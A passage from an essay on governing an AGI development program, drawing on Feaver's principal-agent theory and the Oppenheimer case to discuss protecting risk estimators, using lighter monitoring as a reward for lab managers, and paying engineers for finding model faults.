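An AGI program would need a rule that nobody loses a job or a clearance for estimating a high risk, even if the estimate turns out to be wrong. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission took away the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. The panel that heard his case found him loyal but held his lack of enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb against him. The commission gave other reasons for its decision, but scientists could still easily conclude that giving unwelcome advice was dangerous.

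### Autonomy as a reward

Civilians can also reward good conduct, and Feaver suggests lighter supervision as the reward. He sees the same bargain in Huntington's theory. Lighter supervision costs the government no money, and a director tired of inspections might value it more than a bonus.

Promising managers lighter monitoring if they pass an inspection is risky when civilians cannot judge conduct. In 100 inspections by the competent inspectors from the earlier example, 56 of the 80 honest managers would receive lighter monitoring, but so would 8 of the 20 who had shirked. Those eight could then continue shirking more easily.

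The reward could also tempt managers who deserved it to start shirking. In the original example, the expected penalty under light monitoring was only 5, half of what managers would gain by shirking. The fear of losing their autonomy might still deter them, but even if overseers always withdrew it after discovering a shortcut, managers would have to value it at 50, half the full penalty.

Overseers could instead give managers more freedom in matters that laymen can judge by results, such as hiring, purchasing and the layout of the laboratory. A director who had earned their trust could choose her own suppliers while inspectors kept checking the safety tests. Overseers could also pay engineers for finding serious faults in the model. Engineers might then create faults to report, so someone outside the team would have to check where each fault came from.
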